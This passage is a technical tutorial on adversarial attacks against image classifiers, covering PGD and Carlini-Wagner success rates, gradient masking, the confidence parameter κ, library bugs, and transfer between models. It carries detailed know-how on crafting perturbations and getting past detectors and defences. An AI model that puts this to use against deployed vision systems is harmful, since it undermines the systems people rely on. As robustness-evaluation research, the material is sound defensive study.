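At 8/255 PGD looks like an attack that often fails, and from 64/255 upwards like one that always succeeds.

The iterated sign method's 100% success rate on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also had no limit behind it, because Carlini and Wagner searched over ε and counted a change of any size as a success. On ImageNet, the method reached 99% for random targets and 98% for the least likely class, while their L-infinity attack reached 100% for both. The two attacks differed more in distance, which for the least likely class averaged 0.03 with the iterated sign method and 0.01 with the Carlini-Wagner attack. The gap between the paper's 100% and PGD's success rate at 8/255 therefore mostly reflects the tight limit on PGD.

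An attack without a limit can still fail if its search is weak. Carlini and Wagner also searched over ε for the fast gradient sign method, and with random targets it succeeded on 42% of MNIST images, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images. The method takes a single step in one direction per image, and a larger ε only moves the image further in that direction. If the target class doesn't lie in that direction, the attack fails at any ε.

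The step size and number of steps can also limit PGD, even when ε does not. With ε = 1, 20 steps of 2/255 move each pixel by at most 40/255, or about 0.16, from its starting value. An evaluator who raises ε has to raise the step size or the number of steps as well.

### When "always" is false

An unlimited attack has nothing to find if no valid image gets the wanted label. Changing the constant in the two-pixel classifier from −4.3 to +0.5 produces this situation:

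gap = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 0.5

The gap is smallest at the black image, where it is still 0.5, so the model gives every valid image the true class. Without the pixel box, the nearest adversarial example to (0.9, 0.9) would be about (0.084, −0.188), at a distance of 1.36, but its second pixel is below 0, the value for black, so it isn't a valid image. The Carlini-Wagner search would raise c from 0.001 to 100,000 over its nine runs and fail each time. The search also fails if the confidence parameter requires a larger lead than any image can give.

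This is rare in practice, since any reasonably accurate classifier gives each label to many test images. The argument usually also holds when the defence includes a detector, which rejects images that look tampered with, so that an attacker has to fool the classifier without triggering the detector. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) set detectors to reject 5% of normal images. Most genuine images of another class still pass, and any of them can serve as z.

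More often a solution exists and the search misses it. Masked gradients are a common cause. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish three ways a defence can produce them:

- *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, because the model contains a step such as rounding or because the arithmetic is numerically unstable.
- *Stochastic gradients* vary from one run to the next, because the defence makes random changes to the image or the network.
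- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from very deep computation, for example when the defence runs an optimisation loop on the image before classifying it.

Suppose the original two-pixel classifier (constant −4.3) rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 before computing the gap. The image (0.9, 0.9) becomes (1, 1), with a gap of 2.7. The gradient is zero because a small change to either pixel doesn't alter the rounded value, so PGD started from the original image never moves, even with ε = 1. Athalye and colleagues solve this by computing the output with the real function and the gradient with a smooth substitute. If the substitute ignores the rounding, PGD darkens both pixels by 0.1 per step. After five steps they are at 0.4, the model rounds them to 0, and the gap is −4.3.

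A network can mask its gradients without rounding or randomness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a fully differentiable CIFAR-10 model with an extra convolutional network in front. The model kept about 90.8% accuracy under attack, although its true robust accuracy was below 20%.

The search can also get stuck or end too early. A poor loss function, such as the probability-based ones Carlini and Wagner tried, can cause this, and so can a cap on c or on the number of steps. Cinà and colleagues recorded a success rate of only 86.2% for an unlimited Carlini-Wagner attack in L-infinity.

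Finally, rounding to whole pixel values can undo a success. The two-pixel classifier's nearest adversarial example in L-infinity has both pixels at about 0.6143, or 156.6 on the scale from 0 to 255. Saving the image rounds both to 157, which raises the gap to 0.0098, and the model classifies the image correctly again. Lowering the first pixel to 156 makes the gap −0.002, so the model is wrong again. Carlini and Wagner's repair makes small changes like this one. Rounding can't remove every solution, because z may itself be a stored image whose pixels already have whole values.

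### Using the failure as a warning

Since an adversarial example nearly always exists when the perturbation is unlimited, a success rate below 100% points to a fault in the attack. Athalye and colleagues listed this among five signs of masked gradients. Carlini and colleagues later made it a standard check and recommended plotting the success rate against the perturbation limit until the curve reaches 100%.

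They also conclude that an unlimited attack's success rate is the wrong result to publish, because it should be 100% whether the model is weak or strong. The informative result is the mean or median distance to the adversarial examples. An evaluator can still report a success rate by choosing and stating a distance threshold, then counting any adversarial example beyond it as a failed attack.

Pintor and colleagues automated the check with a program that runs the unlimited attack on ten images and warns if the attack fails on any of them. They applied the program to the original evaluations of seven defences, then repaired the attacks. The accuracies below are for bounded attacks.

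| Defence | Unlimited failures out of 10 | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 10 | 95% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 10 | 75% | 3% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength (one detector) | 8 | 77% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 4 | 67% | 9% |
| Ensemble diversity | 3 | 48% | 0% |
| Random input transformations | 0 | 32% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | 0 | 74% | 1% |

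Ordinary faults caused the five warnings. The ensemble's designers had used only 10 PGD steps, and raising this to 100 reduced accuracy to zero. The attack on the detector took steps proportional to the gradients, which were tiny, so it barely changed the input. Defensive distillation had the numerical problem described earlier. The check did not flag the last two evaluations in the table, which were just as wrong, but other tests revealed their faults.

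### Recent cases

Sabre, a defence accepted at a leading security conference in 2024, failed the check because its designers reported about 92.66% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which the grey-picture argument rules out. To show how easy the error was to spot, Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and a screenshot of the paper, and GPT-4 identified the impossible figure.

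The cause was one line of the evaluation code. Sabre processes each image before classifying it, and this processing was already differentiable, but the code replaced its gradient with a crude substitute. Athalye and colleagues had proposed this technique for steps with no usable gradient. When Carlini removed the line, accuracy fell below 5% on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. With 100 attack steps instead of 7, it fell to 0%, as it did on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

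Sabre's designers then released three revised versions, and Carlini broke each with a tiny edit. The first revision added a rounding function whose gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere. In the second, another rounding step made the gradient exactly zero, so accuracy under PGD appeared to be 90%. In the third, PGD raised accuracy to 100%, but when Carlini put a minus sign in front of the step size, accuracy fell to 4%.

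The check can fail even on networks with no defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had marked a bubble on a ballot. A successful attack must exist, since an attacker with no limit can turn an empty bubble into a filled one. Yet PGD and two related attacks left the accuracy of three ordinary convolutional networks above zero even with unlimited changes, because numerical instability made the computed gradients zero. Mahmood and colleagues avoided the problem with a version of the DLR loss adapted to two classes, which they say can be seen as an untargeted form of Carlini and Wagner's loss. They knew of no earlier case of gradient masking that didn't come from a defence.

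### Does a failed check mean that the defence is weak?

Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD on six published robust models. The unlimited attack failed on at least two of the ten images for every model, and on all ten for one model. They call all six evaluations unreliable.

Auto-PGD's failure with an unlimited budget does not seem enough to reject most of the published accuracies. The existence argument shows that Auto-PGD missed adversarial examples somewhere in the pixel box, but not that it missed any within 8/255, the budget used for those accuracies. A search tuned for a small ball may fail in the whole box for reasons that don't matter inside the ball. For example, Auto-PGD's first step is twice the budget, so with ε = 1 it turns nearly every pixel pure black or pure white, and the search continues from an image unlike any the network saw in training. The failure is a good reason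 to try other attacks, but the published figure may still hold against them. Zimmermann and colleagues similarly say that an evaluation that fails their own test deserves no confidence, but that the defence may still be sound.

### What reaching 100% leaves open

An attack can succeed on every image and still find adversarial examples much further away than necessary. Carlini, Katz and colleagues compared the Carlini-Wagner attack's distances with the proven minimum distances on their small MNIST networks. In L-infinity, the attack's distances were on average about 12% too large, and in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than what the attack had found. The attack got stuck in local minima, and random starting points, which Carlini and Wagner had suggested as a remedy, didn't help much. Gradient descent did find the nearest example when it started a small step towards it, but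 an attacker would already have to know where that example was.

The error can be far larger on networks that are harder to attack. Brendel and colleagues measured median L2 distances on several models after trying up to 96 settings per attack:

| Model | Carlini-Wagner | Boundary-following attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained by Mądry and colleagues | 3.24 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, Kolter and Wong | 2.78 | 1.62 |
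| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, trained by Mądry and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet, no defence | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack did almost as well on three of the five models, but on the first model it made the network look nearly three times as robust as it was. This fits Tramèr and Boneh's finding that training MNIST networks against L-infinity attacks masks their gradients from attacks in other norms.

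Success without a limit is also poor evidence that the same attack works within a small budget. An unlimited attack can use any misclassified image in the whole pixel box, so even a bad search may find one. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examines a defence that adds random noise inside the network. The defence shows none of the checklist's five warning signs, but attacks that average the gradient over many random draws still break it. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes another way a defence can pass the checklist. One part of the loss can have a much larger gradient than the rest and pull the attack in a poor direction, even though no gradient is missing or wrong. Against one such defence, the unlimited attack had a 100% success rate, but PGD within its normal budget reached only 40.14% and so overestimated the defence's robustness.

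PGD's random start can pass the check without using the gradient. With ε = 1, the starting noise can change each pixel by up to 1. On the two-pixel classifier, about 37% of random starts from (0.9, 0.9) are misclassified before the first step, and ten restarts have a 99% chance of including at least one. Multiplying the logits by 100 makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish at the original image but doesn't change these figures. Starting PGD from the original image avoids this.

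Zimmermann and colleagues designed a stricter check that plants an adversarial example inside the budget. For each test image, they keep all of the network except its last layer. They sample some points well inside the ball and others on its surface, then train a new last layer to put the two groups in different classes. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every sampled surface point is an adversarial example for the original image within the budget. They then run the original attack on the modified network. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of images.

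The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed a test of whether their attacks could find planted adversarial examples. One of these defences, by Sarkar and colleagues, had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, and nobody had broken it before. The attack used to evaluate it found the planted examples for only 4% of images. The evaluation code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze these statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example, and the defence's robust accuracy dropped to 1% or less.

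The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. In one, the attack worked, but the code directed it away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label. When the model had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The planted test can't detect this, because the modified network classifies every original image correctly.

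## What does the confidence parameter do to the perturbation?

With the confidence parameter κ at 0, the Carlini-Wagner attack ends at the class boundary, where the model only just gives the wrong label. A positive κ makes the attack continue until the target class's logit exceeds every other class's logit by κ. This takes a larger perturbation, and if κ is too high, no valid image has the required margin.

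### Following the optimiser past the boundary

The full loss of Carlini and Wagner is

f(x + δ) = max(gap, −κ)

and the attack still minimises ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ). The gap is negative once the wanted class is ahead, so a lead of κ is a gap of −κ.

While the gap is above −κ, the loss equals the gap, and its gradient pushes the image towards and then past the boundary. If κ is 3, this continues until the target class leads by 3. The loss is then constant, so only the size term affects the image, moving it back towards the original until the lead falls below 3 and the loss gradient pushes it out again. The image therefore settles where the target class leads by about κ.

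For a linear model with weights w, a step of length r can lower the gap by at most r‖w‖₂. The smallest perturbation that gives a lead of κ therefore has an L2 length of

(gap + κ) / ‖w‖₂

where the gap is that of the original image. (For the L-infinity size, replace the L2 norm of the weights with their L1 norm.) On the two-pixel classifier this is (2 + κ)/5, so each extra logit of lead adds 0.2 to the distance.

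| κ | Image | L2 distance | Probability of wrong class | Smallest c that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.66, 0.58) | 0.40 | 50% | 0.16 |
| 1 | (0.54, 0.42) | 0.60 | 73% | 0.24 |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.26) | 0.80 | 88% | 0.32 |
| 3 | (0.30, 0.10) | 1.00 | 95% | 0.40 |
| 4 | (0.10, 0.00) | 1.20 | 98% | 0.53 |

At κ = 4 the second pixel is already black, so the rest of the change has to come from the first. The distance is therefore 1.204, slightly more than the 1.2 the formula gives.

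The last column matters for any implementation that fixes c instead of searching for it. With c at 0.2, the size term keeps the image from moving farther than a distance of 0.5, where the lead is 0.5, so raising κ from 1 to 3 has no effect.

A very small κ can keep an example adversarial after rounding. Saving an image with 256 levels moves each pixel value by at most 1/510, which can raise this classifier's gap by at most 7/510, or just under 0.014. Setting κ to 0.014 therefore guarantees that the saved example is still misclassified, and adds only 0.003 to the distance. Otherwise, κ = 0 is the best setting for finding the smallest adversarial distance, since any higher value requires more than a misclassification.

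### When no image has the required lead

The two-pixel classifier's gap is lowest at the black image, where it is −4.3, so no image can satisfy a κ of 5. The attack can still cause a misclassification, but whether that counts as a success depends on the code.

In a targeted attack, Carlini's script subtracts κ from the target's logit and counts a success only if that logit is still the highest. With κ at 5 on the two-pixel classifier, the later runs of the search for c turn the image almost black, and the model gives the wrong class a probability of nearly 99%. The script still counts each of these runs as a failure because the wrong class's logit leads by less than 5.

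After nine failures it returns an array of zeros. The script's pixel values run from −0.5 to 0.5, so this is a uniform mid-grey image. An evaluator who passes it to the model without checking for failure may get a wrong label and count a success. In this example the model would mislabel the grey image (0.5, 0.5), which has a gap of −0.8. The evaluator would then record an adversarial example at a distance of 0.57, although the attack had failed at κ = 5 and would have found one at 0.4 with κ = 0.

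The same rule affects leads that are attainable. With κ at 3 and a perfect optimiser, the script's sixth run has a c of 0.325 and ends with a lead of about 2.06. The model misclassifies the image with fairly high confidence, but the run counts as a failure and the script raises c again. This is correct if the attacker needs a lead of 3. But it makes the success rate at a high κ the share of images for which the attack reached that lead, which may be well below the share it can make the model misclassify.

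### Other libraries count differently

Torchattacks includes κ in the loss but not in the success check. It counts any misclassified image as a success and returns the one closest to the original. Suppose a user sets κ to 3 to get a probability of 95% for the wrong class, and allows enough steps. The image crosses the decision boundary at a distance of about 0.41 from the original and continues to about 1.0. The library returns the image from the crossing, where the wrong class has a probability of about 50%, because every later image is further away.

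ARES, another attack library, requires the target class to lead by the full κ in targeted attacks, as Carlini's script does, but its untargeted check has a sign error. The code should add κ to the true class's logit before finding the highest logit, so that an image passes only if the true class trails by κ. It subtracts κ instead, so an image passes even if the true class leads by almost κ. When κ is 3, the unaltered two-pixel image passes because its true class leads by only 2. Its distance is zero, which no later image can beat, so the attack returns the original as its best adversarial example. The error has no effect at the default κ of 0.

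So three implementations of the same attack, run with the same κ, can produce a confident misclassification, a marginal one or none. An easy safeguard is to compute each finished image's lead from its logits and report it next to κ.

Papers also differ in what they call the confidence parameter. *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025), which combines existing attacks, lists a "confidence parameter" c of 10 and a "margin parameter" κ of 0 among its Carlini-Wagner settings. Its c is the penalty weight. A reader who knows κ as the confidence parameter could conclude that the attack required a lead of 10 logits, when it required none.

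### From logits to probabilities

Suppose the wanted class leads each of the others by at least κ. With K classes, the softmax then gives it a probability of at least

1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−κ))

The probability is lowest when all the other classes tie for second place. If only one of them is close, the probability is higher, up to about 1/(1 + e^(−κ)) for a lead of exactly κ.

| Lead | Minimum, 2 classes | Minimum, 10 classes | Minimum, 1,000 classes |
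|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 69.1% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.3% | 12.9% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 99.96% | 95.7% |

A lead of 5 is thus a strong guarantee on CIFAR-10 and a weak one on ImageNet. Turned round, the formula gives the κ that guarantees a probability p:

κ = ln((K − 1) · p / (1 − p))

For 99%, that is 6.8 with ten classes and 11.5 with a thousand.

None of this applies to untargeted attacks, which only require some wrong class to lead the true one. With κ at 5, the true class's probability is at most 0.7%, but the other nine classes of a ten-class model may split the rest almost equally, at about 11% each. The targeted attack is the better choice for an evaluator who needs a confident wrong label.

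### Why κ doesn't compare across models

Multiplying all of a model's logits by the same positive number doesn't change any label or adversarial distance, but it changes how far an image has to move to reach a given lead. If the two-pixel classifier's logits are multiplied by 100, the starting gap becomes 200 and the weights have an L2 norm of 500. A κ of 3 then requires a distance of 203/500, or 0.406, which is barely past the boundary. κ has to be 300 to produce the image (0.3, 0.1) again. Dividing the original logits by 10 makes a κ of 3 impossible, because the largest possible lead, at the black image, is 0.43.

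The logits of real networks differ this much in scale too. The distilled MNIST network's logits were about 83 times larger than an ordinary network's, so a κ of 40 on the distilled network corresponds to roughly 0.5 on the ordinary one.

The probability guarantee holds at any scale, because the softmax depends only on the logits. But κ doesn't determine how far past the boundary the image lies. A better measure of that distance is κ divided by the model's average lead on correctly classified, unaltered images, because this ratio stays the same when the logits are rescaled. The ratio is still only a rough guide across architectures, since the lead may grow at different rates on the two sides of a boundary.

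### Measured sizes on MNIST

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on an ordinary MNIST network with κ from 0 to 60, using nine searches of 1,000 steps. The average sizes were:

| κ | Easiest target: L2 | Random target: L1 | Random target: L2 | Random target: L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.38 | 22.5 | 1.97 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 2.67 | 38.3 | 3.32 | 0.75 |
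| 40 | 3.26 | 61.3 | 4.98 | 0.92 |
| 60 | 4.70 | 82.1 | 6.40 | 0.98 |

Above κ = 0, these averages cover only the images that also fooled a second network, because the experiment was about transfer. With random targets, that was between 44% and 87% of the images. These are probably the easier cases, since the few images that fooled both networks at κ = 0 had an average L2 size of 1.03, about half the average for all images. The true averages at κ = 20, where the selection is strictest, are therefore probably somewhat larger than the table shows.

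With that allowance, the L2 size for random targets grows almost linearly with κ, as it does for a linear model. Each extra logit of lead adds about 0.075, and the size has doubled when κ is a little over 25. An evaluator who left κ at 40 and published the mean distance would make this network look two and a half times as robust as it is.

Between κ = 0 and κ = 60, the L-infinity size less than doubles while the L1 size more than triples, because no pixel can change by more than 1. To gain the extra lead, the attack increasingly has to alter pixels that it changed little at lower κ. For the hardest targets at κ = 40, the average L2 size was 9.1, about the distance from a typical digit to the nearest real digit with another label.

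*EAD* introduced an attack that shows the same effect more clearly. It adds a multiple β of the L1 norm to the Carlini-Wagner objective. After each gradient step, it cancels every pixel change smaller than β and shrinks the others by β, which concentrates the perturbation in fewer pixels. With the easiest targets, the version that keeps the image with the smallest L1 change needed 49% less L1 change than the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 0, but only 22% less at κ = 60. At κ = 60 its largest pixel change averaged 0.985, so it had little room to concentrate the changes further.

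Chen and colleagues also suspect that the optimiser sometimes fails to reach the lead at all when κ is large.

### PGD has no target lead

PGD with cross-entropy goes on to the edge of its ball and ends with whatever lead it finds there. For a linear model and an L2 budget of ε, this lead is ε‖w‖₂ − gap, which is the formula for the Carlini-Wagner distance solved for κ. One attack fixes the size and lets the lead vary from image to image, and the other does the reverse. Take a second image for the two-pixel classifier, (0.7, 0.8), with a gap of 1:

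| Attack | Image with gap 2 | Image with gap 1 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 PGD, ε = 0.8 | size 0.8, lead 2 | size 0.8, lead 3 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 2 | size 0.8, lead 2 | size 0.6, lead 2 |

In the iterated fast gradient method, which is PGD without the random start, ε has much the same effect as κ, although Chen and colleagues write that the method has no parameter like κ. Their experiments used the smallest ε that worked for each image, which puts the result close to the decision boundary, just as κ = 0 does. A fairer comparison with the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 40 would have used a larger ε.

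### Testing a defence that can reject images

Examples made with κ = 0 are a poor test of a defence that includes a detector, because they lie near a class boundary, where the model's top probability is unusually low.

Suppose the two-pixel system rejects every image with a top probability below 85%. It accepts the original image, at 88%, and rejects the κ = 0 example, at 50%. An evaluator who tested only κ = 0 would therefore report a perfect defence, but an example made with a κ of 1.74 passes, at a distance of 0.75. The threshold nearly doubles the smallest distance at which an attack succeeds, and this new distance is the figure to publish. With ten classes, the κ that guarantees 85% is 3.9, and with a thousand it is 8.6. At a fixed budget, targeted PGD can test the same threshold without any κ, because it raises the target class's probability as far as the budget allows.

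A higher κ can also get past detectors that don't measure the probability directly. On the two-pixel classifier, the input sensitivity that Li and colleagues used returns to its normal 0.6 by κ = 2. At κ = 4, however, the sensitivity is only 0.09, and a detector that flags unusually confident predictions or large changes might catch the image.

The evaluator should try a range of κ, from 0 to somewhat above the model's usual lead on genuine images, and count an input as broken if any value produces a wrong label that the system accepts. The attack code must keep only images whose wrong label leads by at least κ. If a library keeps the closest misclassified image regardless of its lead, every κ returns nearly the same boundary example, and the detector appears to catch them all.

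Even if no value of κ evades the detector, the detector may still be weak. The parameter controls only the classifier's logits, so a detector that examines the pixels may reject the image whatever the value of κ. The attack then needs to include the detector's score in its objective, for example as a second penalty with its own weight.

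## Do high-confidence examples transfer better to other models?

An adversarial example transfers when an attacker makes it on one model, the source, and it also fools another, the target. Examples that fool the source by a wide margin generally transfer more often than examples that barely fool it. But a wider margin also requires a larger perturbation, and few experiments separate the effects of margin and perturbation size.

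### Two boundaries in slightly different places

Networks trained for the same task have similar class boundaries, but not identical ones. Suppose a second two-pixel classifier, trained on other images, has

gap = 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 4.0

The second classifier classifies the original image (0.9, 0.9) correctly, with a gap of 2.3. The Carlini-Wagner example made on the first classifier with κ = 0 is (0.66, 0.58). This image has a gap of 0.38 on the second classifier, so it doesn't transfer. The example made with κ = 1 is (0.54, 0.42). Its gap on the second classifier is −0.58, and both classifiers misclassify it. Any attainable κ of 0.4 or more is enough for transfer here.

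Even a large lead on one model may not help an example transfer to another model that responds to different changes in the input. A third classifier, with gap = 4x₁ − 3x₂ + 1.1, also gets the original right, with a gap of 2.0. The attack on the first classifier darkens the two pixels in the ratio 3 to 4. These changes cancel exactly in the third classifier's gap, which stays at 2.0 for every κ up to 3.

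Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, treat the loss as linear and find that transfer depends on how large the target's gradients are and how well they line up with the source's. (A third factor is how irregular the source's loss is.) The first two follow from a short calculation. If the attacker moves the image a distance ε along the source's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

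ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos θ

where g is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The lead on the source doesn't appear in this formula. It matters only through ε, because a larger lead requires a longer step. In the two-pixel example, the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 1 and L2 PGD with a budget of 0.6 produce the same image, so asking whether size or confidence made it transfer has no answer.

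In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks were orthogonal to each other. Under the linear formula, this would mean no transfer, but many untargeted examples did transfer, and the networks' class boundaries lined up well. The formula is therefore only a rough guide for deep networks once perturbations are large.

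### The experiment with κ

Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training images. They attacked one with κ from 0 to 40 and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the other. The share that transferred rose roughly linearly until κ reached about 20, then levelled off near 100%.

Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment on a defensively distilled target network, and transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40. The distilled network's large logits can't explain the difference, because κ measures the logit margin on the source network. A more likely reason is that distillation moved the target's decision boundary further from the source's.

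Carlini and Wagner proposed transferring high-confidence examples from another model as a general test of defences, to be used alongside a direct attack. They argue that a robust model has to resist transferred examples, since otherwise an attacker can attack an easier model and reuse the examples. The test needs no gradients from the defended model, so a defence can't pass it just by making its gradients useless.

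The classifier that rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 stops PGD at its starting image, but an attacker can create examples on the same classifier without rounding and transfer them. With κ = 0 the attack still fails, because (0.66, 0.58) rounds to (1, 1). With κ = 1 the image rounds to (1, 0), where the gap is −1.3, so the defended model misclassifies it.

### What happens when κ is too high

Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on MNIST, transferring examples from an ordinary network to a distilled one with κ up to 60. They also tested EAD, their version of the Carlini-Wagner attack with an added L1 penalty. The table shows the share of images that the distilled network gave the attacker's chosen label.

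| κ | Carlini-Wagner, easiest target | Carlini-Wagner, random target | Carlini-Wagner, hardest target | EAD, random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4% | 1.1% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 42.2% | 6.5% | 0% | 8.4% |
| 20 | 92.9% | 44.4% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 78.1% | 23.0% | 76.3% |
| 40 | 100% | 87.4% | 21.0% | 95.2% |
| 50 | 100% | 80.6% | 0.5% | 98.6% |
| 60 | 100% | 67.9% | 0% | 90.0% |

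The Carlini-Wagner attack peaked at 87.4% with random targets, below the 100% that Carlini and Wagner reported at the same κ. One reason may be that Chen and colleagues used 1,000 steps per search, a tenth of the original script's default.

Transfer falls after κ = 40 because, with harder targets, the attack increasingly fails on the source model itself, which leaves nothing to transfer. The fall doesn't mean that very confident examples transfer badly. With the easiest targets, where a large lead is attainable, transfer stays at 100%. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes the same pattern on MNIST, with a peak at κ = 50, and gives the same reason. An evaluator can avoid the ambiguity by reporting both the share of images on which the attack reached the required lead and the share of those that transferred.

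### Size or confidence?

None of these curves isolates the effect of confidence, because the perturbation also grows with κ. A clean test would make several adversarial examples from the same image, with perturbations of equal L2 norm but different confidence margins on the source model. The published results allow only rougher comparisons.

A comparison by Chen and colleagues suggests that the length of a perturbation alone doesn't determine whether it transfers. They ran the L-infinity version of the iterated fast gradient method with the smallest budget that fooled the source model. Its perturbations had an average L2 length of 3.47, and 1.7% of the examples transferred. The Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 20 produced higher-confidence examples, and 44.4% of them transferred. Those that transferred had a similar average L2 length, 3.32. The comparison has two weaknesses. The 3.32 average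 excludes the images that didn't transfer, which probably needed larger changes. The Carlini-Wagner perturbations were also about three times as large when measured in L-infinity.

A second set of results suggests that the lead isn't enough either. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, made examples on ordinary MNIST networks and tested them on the adversarially trained network that Mądry's group had released. They used either one source network or three at once. Four of their untargeted results happen to have nearly the same L2 size:

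| Attack | Sources | κ | Average L2 size | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 1 | 50 | 3.87 | 46.9% |
| EAD, β = 0.001 | 1 | 50 | 3.78 | 53.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3 | 30 | 3.70 | 71.3% |
| EAD, β = 0.001 | 3 | 30 | 3.69 | 83.5% |

The two attacks with the lower κ transferred better because they had to fool three networks instead of one. The L1 penalty also improved transfer, at the same κ and almost the same L2 size. These sizes cover only the examples that transferred, so easy images are probably overrepresented, most of all where transfer is rarest. The true sizes in the first two rows may therefore be even larger, which would widen the difference.

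A third comparison holds the L-infinity limit fixed. Mądry and colleagues attacked an independently trained copy of their robust MNIST network, using PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss and a limit of 0.3, and tested the images on the original network. Its accuracy was 97.0% with the ordinary loss and 96.4% with κ raised to 50. The effect is small, but the test was weak because a higher κ changes the attack only after the copy misclassifies the image. The copy was robust too, so this probably never happened for most images.

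Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show a larger difference. When they attacked the network directly, PGD with cross-entropy and PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss were almost equally strong. When they made the examples on a copy of the network, the original network's accuracy was 64.2% with cross-entropy and 78.7% with the Carlini-Wagner loss. Confidence would explain this, since with κ at 0 the Carlini-Wagner loss stops once the wrong class has a narrow lead, while cross-entropy keeps widening the lead. But an attack that stops early may also leave some pixels short of the limit, so even here the perturbations may have differed in size.

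The ImageNet evidence has the opposite problem, since perturbation size varied and nobody measured the wrong class's lead. Liu and colleagues used an optimisation attack related to Carlini-Wagner, with the size penalty switched off. With a small learning rate, the Adam optimiser found adversarial examples with a root-mean-square change of less than 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. These fooled the source network but transferred poorly. Raising the learning rate to 4 increased the change to about 23, and the other networks then classified only 5% to 39% of the images correctly. The larger perturbations probably also gave the wrong class a larger lead.

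A root-mean-square change of 23 is very large for an adversarial perturbation. At least one pixel value must change by at least 23/255, nearly three times the usual L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10. For comparison, the untargeted perturbations that Carlini and Wagner found on another ImageNet network had an average L2 size of 0.32, a root-mean-square change of about 0.16.

Demontis and colleagues say it is widely acknowledged that higher-confidence examples transfer better, though they require more modification. They used only maximum-confidence attacks because of this expected advantage, so their experiments don't test the claim. A larger confidence margin, which κ controls, probably does improve transfer beyond the effect of the larger perturbation, at least among examples from the same attack. How much it helps at a fixed perturbation size is unknown.

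### A transfer result needs a size beside it

Carlini and Wagner advise designers of defenses to show that high-confidence examples fail to transfer to the defended model. No accurate classifier could meet this standard if perturbations could be any size.

The network from Mądry's group resists most L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, but 99.1% of the untargeted Carlini-Wagner examples that Sharma and Chen made on three source networks with κ = 50 fooled it. The changes in those examples had an average L-infinity size of 0.94, far larger than the network was trained to resist.

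PGD gives similar results when its budget is large enough. Sharma and Chen tried budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 and found that PGD was weak at 0.3, but at 0.8 its untargeted examples transferred 99.9% of the time. These examples had an average L2 size of 13.3, more than the distance from a typical digit to the nearest real digit with another label, so we can learn very little about the defence from their success.

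For targeted attacks on three source models, which attack looks better depends on the norm. The Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 50 transferred 92.9% of the time with an average L2 size of 8.0, while PGD at its best budget transferred 68.5% of the time with an average of 8.9. In L-infinity, however, PGD's changes were at most 0.6, while the Carlini-Wagner changes averaged 0.99.

### How well PGD examples transfer

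Mądry and colleagues measured how well PGD examples transfer between CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255. They used a simple architecture and a wider one, and compared seven-step PGD with the single-step fast gradient sign method. The last two columns show the target's accuracy, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

| Source | Target | No attack | Single step | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, ordinary | Simple, ordinary | 92.7% | 32.9% | 6.6% |
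| Simple, ordinary | Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 34.9% | 10.9% |
| Wide, ordinary | Wide, PGD-trained | 87.3% | 85.6% | 86.0% |
| Wide, PGD-trained | Wide, PGD-trained | 87.3% | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| Wide, PGD-trained | Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 80.6% | 79.7% |

PGD examples transferred extremely well between ordinary networks. Mądry and colleagues deliberately chose networks with similar architectures because this was probably the worst case for a defender.

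Examples from an ordinary network lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy only slightly, from 87.3% to 86.0%. Examples from another PGD-trained network lowered it to 64.2%, and a direct attack with the same number of steps lowered it to 50.0%. An evaluator who used only an undefended source, as Carlini and Wagner suggest, would have missed most of the adversarial examples within the budget. Passing the transfer test is therefore poor evidence that a defence is strong, although the test can expose a weak one.

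### Can an attack fit its source too closely?

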